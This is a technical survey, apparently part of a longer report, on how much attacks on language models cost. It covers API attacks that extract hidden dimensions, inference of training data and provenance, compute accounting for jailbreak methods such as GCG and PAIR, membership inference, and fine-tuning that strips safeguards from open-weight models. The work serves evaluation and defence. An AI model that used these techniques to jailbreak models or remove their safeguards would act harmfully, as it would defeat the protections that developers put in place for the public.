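| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The attack recovers $W$ only up to multiplication by an unknown $h\times h$ matrix. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

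In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness. On a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the singular values dropped between indices 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated the model's width at 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs could have inflated the measurement. They also argue that providers should consider leaving this access open, since customers can use it to detect unannounced changes to a model.

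### What happened after providers restricted access

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack, but at first the changes mainly made it more expensive. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still accepted biases and returned the log-probability of the most likely token. An attacker could find any other token's log-probability by searching for the smallest bias that made the model output it.

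*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed biases too and returned only the log-probability of the token the model generated. Finlayson and colleagues had expected removing biases to work because they knew of no way to recover full outputs without them. Ellis and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need full outputs. Their method, NightVision, sends strange prompts, such as mixtures of scripts and emoji, to which a model might respond with almost any token. It sends each prompt up to a million times and records the log-probabilities of the tokens the model generates. It then keeps a set of tokens that appeared for many prompts and estimates the rank of the smaller table formed by their log-probabilities.

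NightVision also measures how long the model takes to answer. For long prompts of $\ell$ tokens, the time is roughly

$$T\approx\beta L\ell^2 h+\alpha$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The attacker estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from public models, inserts the estimate of $h$ and solves for $L$. Width and depth together give an approximate number of parameters.

On 32 public models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, average errors in depth and parameter count reached about 53%, even when the attacker had an accurate width. Finding the width typically took about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the attack by Carlini and colleagues. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. Ellis and colleagues ran the models themselves, so the timing method may do worse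 on a commercial service with unknown hardware and other customers' traffic.

Hiding probabilities does not fully protect a model that still accepts logit biases. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered a small model's entire output layer, up to an unknown transformation, using only which tokens the model generated.

An attacker can roughly estimate a model's size from its text output alone. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, asks models for the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, because larger models remember more of them. This takes 123,000 short prompts per model. For 19 public models that use all their parameters for every token, the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. Many large models are mixtures of experts,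 which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the method gives only a lower bound. The bounds were correct for all 16 such models tested but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Among commercial models, the method gives lower bounds of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4.

### Training data and parent models

The tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, can reveal some details of the training data. Developers usually build it by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text. The order of the merges shows which pairs were most common, and *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses that order to work out what the sample contained. It estimates that 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the sample for Claude's was code.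 However, a developer may train the model itself on a different mixture.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixture of data categories used to fine-tune a model with public weights. The method moves in small steps from the original model's weights to the fine-tuned model's weights. At each step, it measures how strongly training on samples from each category would push the weights in the direction of that step. The best versions estimated each category's share with an average error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, two small, older language models. Assuming equal shares gave an error of 0.154. The attacker must already have a list of possible categories and samples from each, so the method doesn't discover unknown sources.

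Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, instead look for a substitute for the fine-tuning data. They compare the original and fine-tuned weights and pick public documents that would have a similar effect on the model. On a news classification task, a model trained on their selection reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly selected documents and 88% for the benchmark they aimed to match. This doesn't reveal whose records were in the training set, but it may be enough for an attacker who needs data for a surrogate.

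A correct guess about a network's training data may not come from its weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a language model asked to identify a dataset from the weights may simply name a likely public one. Such a guess is about as useful to an attacker as one based on the weights, but a developer can't prevent it by changing what it publishes about them.

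When a developer fine-tunes a public model, an attacker may want to know which one, because Pradhan and colleagues' attack did very badly with the wrong model. Given the weights of two models, the method in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) can tell whether one is a fine-tuned, pruned or compressed descendant of the other or the two were trained independently, but it can't tell which of two related models came first. It also distinguishes descendants from distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs without inheriting its weights.

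Other methods use a model's outputs. *Stemma* (2026) tests whether a suspect model belongs to the same family as a known one, and reports more consistent results than earlier methods, whose signals could change with the prompt or the deployment. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the tendency of models to retain examples seen late in training better than those seen early. A developer that knows the order of its own training data can check another model for this pattern, but an outsider usually doesn't know that order. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 candidates as possible parents of five distilled models. The true parent came first once and second four times, usually behind a close relative. The method could not reliably identify the model whose outputs each distilled model had learned from.

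### What secrecy still protects

Restricting access has made a model's hidden dimension harder to recover. In early 2024 an attacker could get the exact number for between one dollar and a few hundred dollars. Two years later, the best attack on the restricted interfaces cost far more and gave only an approximate answer. The restrictions help against attackers with small budgets, but they took away a feature customers had used to block unwanted words and control the format of answers. One well-funded attacker could still publish the number for everyone else, and the developer couldn't change it without building a new model. The hidden dimension therefore falls short of what Kerckhoffs required of a key.

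How much attackers gain from recovering a detail also depends on what they can do with it. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer. Knowing a classifier's family only slightly helped attackers evade it.

No known method recovers the full weights of a large commercial language model from queries. Nor does any known method recover its exact training set, complete training code, learning-rate schedule, order of training examples, random seed or data-filtering rules. However, attackers can sometimes confirm or reconstruct individual training records, or narrow down a setting when they know its likely values.

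Attackers who can't compute undisclosed settings may still be able to steal them. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes compromised training software that secretly sends the attacker the learning rate, optimiser, weight decay, warm-up and batch size. The attacker and the software use the same predetermined list of possible values, which allows $37\times3\times4\times4\times4=7{,}104$ combinations, so the software needs to send only about 13 bits.

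## How an attacker's computing power should be counted

Researchers state attackers' budgets in units that are hard to compare. The attackers on Magika trained up to 4,096 surrogates, NightVision used about 400 billion tokens, and Moon and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries per image. The invented handbag seller has 300 uploads and 200 hours on a graphics processor, and uploads can't be converted into hours. The usual units are queries to the target, floating-point operations (FLOPs) and money, and the choice of unit can change which attack looks strongest. Much of the recent debate about these units concerns jailbreaks, where one attempt can use many times as much computing power as another.

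### Adding up floating-point operations

To process one token, a language model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which computes the model's output, therefore costs about

$$C_{\text{fwd}}\approx 2NL$$

Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens of text (a forward pass) takes about $2NL$ floating-point operations (FLOPs). A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the FLOPs for everything that runs during a jailbreak, including the target, any second model that writes prompts for the attacker, and the judge, a model that decides whether an answer counts as a success.

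Suppose a target with 8 billion parameters writes an answer of 250 tokens. A judge of the same size then reads 2,000 tokens, including its own instructions:

$$2\times(8\times10^{9})\times250=4\times10^{12},\qquad 2\times(8\times10^{9})\times2{,}000=32\times10^{12}$$

The attempt takes 36 TFLOPs in total, 4 for the target and 32 for the judge that checks the answer. An attacker who reads the answers in person needs no judge, so the attempt takes only 4 TFLOPs and some of the attacker's time.

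Ehghaghi and colleagues then limit the number of attempts per request and measure the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within that limit, which they call the risk, and the average computing used per request. Raising the limit step by step gives a risk-compute curve. In an invented example with four requests, each attempt uses 36 TFLOPs and the attack stops once it succeeds. It succeeds on the first attempt for one request, on the second for another and on the fourth for another, and it never succeeds on the last request.

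| Limit on attempts | Risk | Average attempts used | Average computing per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1 | 36 TFLOPs |
| 2 | 50% | 1.75 | 63 TFLOPs |
| 4 | 75% | 2.75 | 99 TFLOPs |

The compute to 50% risk is the average compute used per request, including failed ones, at the lowest compute limit where at least half of the requests succeed. Here the attacker uses 252 TFLOPs on four requests, so the average is 63 TFLOPs. Two of the requests succeed, so the attacker uses 126 TFLOPs per success.

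### A discrepancy in the published totals

Some of the computing totals that Ehghaghi and colleagues report are too small to fit their own formula. One example involves Tulu 3, a family of public models with 8 billion parameters that includes a version from each stage of training. Against the earliest version, a black-box attack called JailBroken reached 50% risk at 9.2 TFLOPs. An attack needs at least one attempt to succeed, and by the formula a single attempt with typical text lengths should take about 36 TFLOPs.

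Other published totals are also lower than the estimated compute for a single step or attempt. Each step of GCG, a white-box attack, takes the equivalent of about 131 forward passes of roughly 100 tokens, plus the compute for generating and judging an answer. That is about 246 TFLOPs, but the published total for reaching 50% on the same model is 59.3. For a target with 0.5 billion parameters, where the judge accounts for nearly all the compute, one JailBroken attempt should take about 32 TFLOPs, but the published total is 8.2.

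All three totals are about a quarter of the computation needed for one step, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the same factor applies to all the results, comparisons between attacks are unaffected, but the absolute figures could be four times too low.

### Knowing more and paying more

An attacker's knowledge and an attack's cost are separate matters, as the results for Tulu3-DPO show. This is a later version of the same model, trained on examples of which of two answers is better:

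| Attack | Access to the target | Compute to 50% risk | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights | 521 TFLOPs | 52% |
| PAIR | Queries | 80 TFLOPs | 75% |
| JailBroken | Queries | 41 TFLOPs | 67% |

The GCG attack needed about 13 times as much computing as the JailBroken attack and succeeded less often. An attacker who has the model's weights can also run JailBroken, so an evaluator who tests only GCG will overestimate how much computing a well-informed attacker needs.

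The limit of ten steps also favours quick attacks. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, gave GCG 500 steps. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the compute needed to reach 50% risk as infinite when an attack doesn't reach it in ten steps, even though it might with more. This happened with both GCG and PAIR on another version of Tulu 3.

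How much more computation one attack takes than another depends on whether the evaluator counts the judge model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a GCG step takes about 7 times as much computation as a JailBroken attempt when the judge is included. Without the judge, the GCG step takes about 214 TFLOPs and the JailBroken attempt about 4, a ratio of more than 50. A budget in FLOPs is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator lists the models it covers.

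A larger target also takes more compute to attack simply because it takes more compute to run. Among the Qwen2.5 models, GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk against the version with 7 billion parameters as against the one with 0.5 billion. By the formula, each step against the larger model takes nearly 5 times as much compute, so only a factor of about 4 can come from needing more steps. JailBroken needed 2.8 times as much compute against the larger model. Most of that attack's compute goes to running the judge, which was the same for both targets, so nearly all of the increase came from extra attempts.

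Whether a defence increases the compute an attack needs can depend on what the attacker knows. Extra safety training for the model Qwen3-4B raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs for JailBroken, which needs only queries. GCG, which needs the model's weights, didn't reach 50% against the original model within ten steps, but reached it against the safety-trained model at 189 TFLOPs. The training would therefore be a small improvement for a developer who expects attackers to have only queries, but a loss for one who plans to publish the weights.

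### Counting calls to the target

An outsider can't calculate the FLOPs of a commercial model whose provider keeps its size secret, which is one reason *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the target instead. The paper adds that every black-box attack has to call the target, whereas only some use a second model or a judge. Providers also limit calls and watch for abuse, so each extra call brings the attacker closer to a warning or a closed account.

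A simple calculation shows why this risk matters. If each call has an independent chance $d$ of getting the account closed, the attacker still has the account after $n$ calls with probability

$$(1-d)^n$$

If $d$ were 2%, for example, this probability would be 90% after 5 calls and 13% after 100. A FLOP count doesn't reflect this difference, because a hundred short calls may take no more computing than a few long ones.

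In their tests, every separately generated answer counts as a call, including refusals and answers that arrive together in a batch. They gave eleven attacks the same number of calls, and the order of the attacks changed with the budget. Two of them are TAP, which uses a second language model, and Best-of-N, which doesn't:

| Target | Calls allowed per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
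| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Average of five models, other requests | 5 | 36.4% | 27.2% |
| Average of five models, other requests | 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Average of five models, other requests | 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% |

On Llama-3.1-8B the final gap is only nine requests out of 200, which would be weak evidence on its own, but the average of five models shows the same reversal. TAP would look like the stronger test in a paper that allowed each attack 5 calls, while Best-of-N would look stronger in one that allowed 100.

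Which attack succeeds more often at a given number of calls depends on the target model. With 100 calls against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 85.0% of requests and Best-of-N on 54.5%. Against gpt-oss-120b, a public model from OpenAI, TAP succeeded on 22.5% and Best-of-N on 71.0%. An evaluator therefore needs the full curve of success rate against number of calls for the model being tested.

Large budgets also give the judge more chances to be wrong. When Boreiko and colleagues compared six judges with human ratings of 2,000 answers, the judges counted as successes between 3% and 10% of the answers that people hadn't. If a judge made such errors independently at a rate of 4%, a useless attack would appear to succeed on 18% of requests after 5 calls and 98% after 100. The judge that He and colleagues used can't have been that unreliable, because one attack scored 0% against gpt-oss-120b after 100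 calls on each of 200 requests. But even rare errors accumulate, so people need to check high scores at large budgets more than scores at small ones.

### When the units disagree

He and colleagues report calls to the attacker's own model separately, and on that count the order changes again. These are two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B at the point where each reached 60% success:

| Attack | Calls to the target allowed per request | Average calls to the attacker's model |
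|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |

ReNeLLM is much the better choice for an attacker who fears detection, and PAIR for one who is short of computing power. Adding the calls together would hide the difference. ReNeLLM makes about 18 calls in all and PAIR at most about 20, to models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a total in FLOPs might hardly separate them. (The table also leaves out ReNeLLM's calls to a third model.)

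He and colleagues acknowledge that counting calls ignores the length of the text, the provider's prices and the work of people who write prompts by hand. In their tests, models that reason before answering could generate three times as many tokens per call as the others. Their argument about detection also doesn't apply to an attacker who has downloaded the target, as anyone can with Llama-3.1-8B. On the attacker's own machine, nobody limits the calls or closes the account, and a call takes only computing power. FLOPs are therefore a better measure for that attacker, and calls are better for one who uses a commercial service.

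### Time and money

Running time is easy to measure but depends on the hardware, while the number of FLOPs does not. One attack that Boreiko and colleagues tested normally stops after a minute, and they changed this rule because some machines do more work in a minute than others.

An attacker weighs the cost of an attack in money against the expected gain, and that cost can include expenses that FLOPs don't measure, such as new accounts, stolen information and wages. But prices change, and researchers seldom report them. Ehghaghi and colleagues note only that the factor for converting FLOPs to dollars depends on the hardware or the contract.

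The reported running times allow a rough estimate of cost. For 200 requests with up to ten steps each, the black-box attacks took 0.5 to 1 hour on one graphics processor, and GCG took 3 to 10 hours. If the processor rents for an assumed $1 an hour, a black-box attack costs at most half a cent per request and GCG costs 1.5 to 5 cents. GCG is at least three times as expensive, but the difference of less than 5 cents per request is trivial.

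This weakens Ehghaghi and colleagues' hope that computing costs will deter attackers. A defence would have to multiply GCG's cost by 2,000 to raise it from 5 cents to $100 per request. The differences between models in their tests were all far smaller than that. For attacks this cheap, the need for an account, the risk of losing it and the attacker's own time probably matter more than computing costs.

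### Work that somebody else has paid for

A count of FLOPs can also leave out work done before the attack began. Boreiko and colleagues count every model that runs during an attack, but they point out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would still register as zero FLOPs. Two of the five attacks they tested start from prompts or endings prepared earlier, so the FLOP counts for those attacks leave out part of the work involved.

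If finding a reusable attack costs $F$ once and each use costs $c$, then spreading the cost over $m$ uses gives

$$c+\frac{F}{m}$$

per use. With an invented $F$ of 1 million TFLOPs and $c$ of 4, the first use alone costs 1,000,004 TFLOPs, but over 10,000 uses the average is 104. If the finder publishes the result, everyone else pays only 4. An evaluation should therefore report $F$ and $c$ separately and ask who paid for $F$. An evaluator who charges the full search to every attacker will make the system look much safer than it is.

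Boreiko and colleagues consider ready-made attacks of limited value because developers are likely to block them in newer models. Results from He and colleagues partly support this. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed prompts that uses no second model, succeeded on an average of 91.2% of requests against five models, including GPT-4o. On the same requests, it succeeded 33% of the time against GPT-5 and 11% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer tests used a different judge, but this explains little of the drop, since switching judges lowered the scores of the two models in both sets of tests by only 3 and 6 points. It is unclear whether the developers blocked these prompts or improved their models more generally. The older models remain exposed, and nobody can recall the copies of a public model that people have already downloaded.

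The question of who pays also bears on whether a costly attack is a sign of a good defence. Boreiko and colleagues studied filters that reject text with unusually high perplexity. One filter measures it with a table of how often pairs of tokens occur together, and another uses the language model itself. They adapted their strongest attack to each filter and ran it on 50 requests against Llama2-7B:

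| Filter | Attack success rate | Median computing per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34,200 TFLOPs |
| Table of token pairs | 62% | 51,700 TFLOPs |
| Language model | 62% | 234,000 TFLOPs |

Attacks on the filter that uses the language model needed 4.5 times as much computing power as attacks on the other filter, but just as many succeeded. By the standard of Ehghaghi and colleagues, it is the better defence because attackers need more computing power. Boreiko and colleagues say it gives a false sense of security, because testers with limited computing power would give up before finding jailbreaks that exist. Earlier attempts to get past such filters had indeed done badly.

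Both positions are reasonable, and which one applies depends largely on whether attackers can share what they find. If every request needs a new search, every attacker has to do the extra computation each time, but if one successful prompt works for many people, only the person who finds it does. On a processor that performs an assumed $10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the longer search takes about 39 minutes and the shorter one about 9, so even the longer search is within reach of most attackers. These figures leave out a standard shortcut that avoids repeated calculations, so the real times could be shorter.

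### Computing spent on training

Attacks that train their own models need far more computation. Training requires a forward and a backward pass for every token, so it takes about $3\times2NL=6NL$ FLOPs, where $L$ is now the number of training tokens. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, which compares the target with shadow models, requires this much computation for every shadow model. For years this kept researchers from trying it on pretrained language models of any size. They used attacks that needed less computation, which often did little better than guessing, and nobody knew whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little information.

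In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), many of them at Google DeepMind, tested these attacks by training more than 4,000 models similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 on text from the web. The models had between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters, and in the main tests each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, in a single pass over its data. Each attack used 128 shadow models, trained with the target's architecture and settings on random halves of the same pool of text.

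They scored the attack by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the training set above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The computing costs below follow from the $6NL$ formula:

| Parameters | Training tokens per model | Computing for 128 shadow models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 1.5 million TFLOPs | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 110 million TFLOPs | 0.699 |
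| 140 million | 2.8 billion | 300 million TFLOPs | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 6.0 billion | 1.4 billion TFLOPs | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 9.8 billion | 3.7 billion TFLOPs | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 12.1 billion | 5.6 billion TFLOPs | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 20.4 billion | 16 billion TFLOPs | 0.553 |

The attack on the largest model took about 140 times as much computing as the attack on the 85-million-parameter model and did much worse. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results at every size. They don't know why the results varied so much, though they suspect small differences between training runs. The attacker can do little to reduce the computing needed, because the shadow models have to resemble the target. When the training data grows in proportion to the model, the computing grows with the square of the model's size, so the same attack on an 8-billion-parameter model would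 take about $10^{12}$ TFLOPs.

On a processor that performs $10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the attack on the largest model in the table would take about five years. In the handbag seller's 200 hours, the processor would perform 72 million TFLOPs, too few even for the attack on the 85-million-parameter model. Such attackers could still use fewer shadow models, and Hayes and colleagues measured how much this would weaken the attack. Against the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC stayed below 0.7 however many shadow models they used. It rose by 13.3% when they went from 1 shadow model to 8, by another 7.6% from 8 to 64, and by only 0.2% from 128 to 256.

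More computing power had therefore almost stopped helping, at least by this measure. But AUC averages over all thresholds, so extra shadow models could still help an attacker identify a few people with near certainty while barely changing the AUC.

As with jailbreaks, the best attack depended on the attacker's computing power. With four shadow models, RMIA, a method designed to work with few of them, had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA had 0.594. With 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658. An evaluator who runs LiRA with fewer shadow models to represent an attacker with less computing power would underestimate that attacker, who could switch to RMIA.

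How the developer trained the target could matter more than how much computing power the attacker used. Hayes and colleagues trained one 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The shadow models took the same computing power in both cases, but the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 with one pass to 0.744 with two. When they trained a 140-million-parameter model repeatedly on about 500,000 examples, the attack became almost perfect after 13 passes.

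Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, and attacks on fine-tuned models can take very little computation. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) needs no shadow models. It compares the probabilities that the fine-tuned model gives to a text with those from the public model the developer started from, which takes one forward pass through each model. For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 128-token text, the two passes take about 0.06 TFLOPs in total.

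On a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the attack found 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. An earlier attack, which needs about 42 forward passes per text and fine-tunes a model of its own, found 17.5%. In this case, access to the original model, which OpenAI had already paid to train, took the place of computing power. The attacker also needs to see the fine-tuned model's token probabilities.

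How well the attack works with little computing power also depends on the target. It found 82.6% of members when the developer updated all of GPT-2's weights on a set of news articles, but 1.5% when the developer used LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added weights. Ilić and colleagues didn't compare their attack with LiRA using a large set of shadow models, so how much an attacker could still gain by training them is unknown.

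## Attackers who have the weights but differ in data, computing power and settings

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any attacker who downloads them has white-box access. Threat models for these open-weight models can then differ only in the attacker's data, computing power, training settings and skill. All of these matter because an attacker who has the weights can search for clever prompts and also fine-tune the model to undo the developer's safety measures. Researchers call such fine-tuning "tampering", a term that also covers direct changes to the model's internal activations.

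A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why these measures fail once a model's weights are openly released. Users can switch off the filters and keep their copies. There may be a great many copies; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, was downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Developers therefore have to build safeguards into the weights and test whether they survive further training.

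The two main kinds of safeguard are refusal safeguards, which train the model to decline harmful requests that it could answer, and ignorance safeguards, which try to ensure that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. An attacker can remove a refusal by changing only the model's behaviour, which may take a few dozen examples, but has to supply the knowledge if the model really lacks it.

### What a claim of resistance has to state

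Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A claim that a model "resists fine-tuning" therefore needs a limit. Write $A(\theta;D,T,s)$ for the model an attacker gets by training the weights $\theta$ for $T$ steps on data $D$ with settings $s$, and $H$ for a score of how harmful the result is. The claim then takes the form

$$\max_{D\in\mathcal D,\ s\in\mathcal S,\ T\le T_0} H\big(A(\theta;D,T,s)\big)\le h$$

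where $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal S$ are the datasets and settings open to the attacker, $T_0$ is the largest number of steps and $h$ is the highest acceptable score. Without $\mathcal D$, $\mathcal S$ and $T_0$ the claim means nothing. With a learning rate close to zero, for instance, any safeguard will survive a million steps.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker won't use a large fraction of the computing power it took to train the original model, because with that much the attacker could train a model without safeguards.

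### The tamper-resistance claim of 2024

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a method called TAR. It starts with an ordinary safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of a dangerous topic, then rehearses attacks on it. In each round, TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps, measures how well they worked, and adjusts the original weights so that they would work less well. It minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb E_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

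The first term is large when the simulated attacks succeed, and the second is large when the model loses its general abilities. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between them.

The tests measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but are not hazardous themselves, and guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and 35.2% on average after the attacks, whereas models with older safeguards recovered to between 61% and 66%. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by about 11 percentage points.

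The TAR paper originally claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attackers. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this claim on the TAR team's released models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They kept to the team's threat model and ran their attacks for only 1,000 steps.

First they repeated three of the original attacks, changing only the random seed. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought the biology score to about 45%. Over five runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original figures lay within the range of the five runs, so the TAR paper's results were real but happened to favour the defence.

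When an attack's success depends partly on chance, an attacker can improve the odds by repeating it and keeping the best result. If an attack works in 30% of runs, it works at least once in five independent runs with probability $1-0.7^5\approx 83\%$. A limit of 1,000 steps per run therefore does little to constrain the attacker unless the number of runs is also limited.

Other small changes had similar effects. The attacks worked more reliably with a standard public training program than with the TAR team's own, and a different learning-rate schedule made them more reliable still. One version of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the usual test format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. The TAR team had released a second version that didn't have this weakness,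 but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model.

Qi and colleagues also criticise averaging results across attackers. Of the 28 attackers, 20 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and both broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%. The defence would look successful, but an attacker would choose one of the two attacks that work.

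RepNoise, another defence from 2024, had a similar problem. In the original evaluation, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The evaluation code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times, the defended model's worst result was almost as bad as the undefended model's at two of the three learning rates. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also largely restored the harmful behaviour, so the defence can't have removed the underlying ability.

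A revised version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds" of steps. It tests up to 26 attackers, who train for 500 steps by default, and acknowledges that protection against methods such as LoRA varies. The gap between the first claim and the retest is typical of the field. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write that papers introducing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples, but that the best result they know of from other researchers' tests is several hundred steps.

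### Filtering the training data

Both defences tried to suppress knowledge the model already had, whereas O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This strict filter removed about 8% of the documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged from the last stage of training, and put these back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

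The attackers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers related to the filtered topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Afterwards, the filtered models still performed much worse than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

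The test stopped at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show where the protection fails. O'Brien and colleagues report the average of four attacks, two with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, all at the same learning rate. They concede that other attacks would probably recover more. A wider search over settings would be a useful check, given what happened to TAR.

Filtering also does nothing about knowledge that the attacker puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular paper. With that summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding Circuit Breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An evaluation that lists only training steps would miss this attacker, whose main resource is a document. (If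 the document is easy to find, the attacker could also read it without the model.)

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 steps is enough. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, which costs about $100 at an assumed $3 an hour for each. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more.

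O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the scarcer resource. The attackers in their test used 24,453 documents that the makers of WMDP had already collected, and all of WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. They think a comparable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to get. If so, their test gave the attacker the most expensive resource for free while limiting the cheapest. But nobody has measured how the effort spent on such data relates to the attack's success.

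Milder filtering may achieve little. OpenAI reduced several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general abilities and had no such reduction.

### Searching for the attacker's best settings

An attacker who doesn't know which settings will defeat a safeguard can search for them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) build this search into the test. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, or 360 trials per model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer.

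An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search can pick attacks that make the model much less capable. Qwen3-8B's score, for example, fell from 59% to 18% when the attacker maximised harmfulness alone.

Every model scored above 0.74 after the worst attack on it, including five with defences built in. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's general score from about 0.45 to 0.18. In a smaller test, size gave no protection, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.93 after fine-tuning with 64 examples.

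Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps and to data of which only 2% was harmful. Against this attacker, a defence called Booster, with better-chosen settings, brought the score for Qwen3-8B after the attack down from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attacker, no version of Booster or the other defence in this test got the score below 0.82. The weaker attacker resembles a customer of a fine-tuning service that screens out most harmful data, but someone who has downloaded the weights would not be limited to 64 steps.

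### The attacker OpenAI simulated before a release

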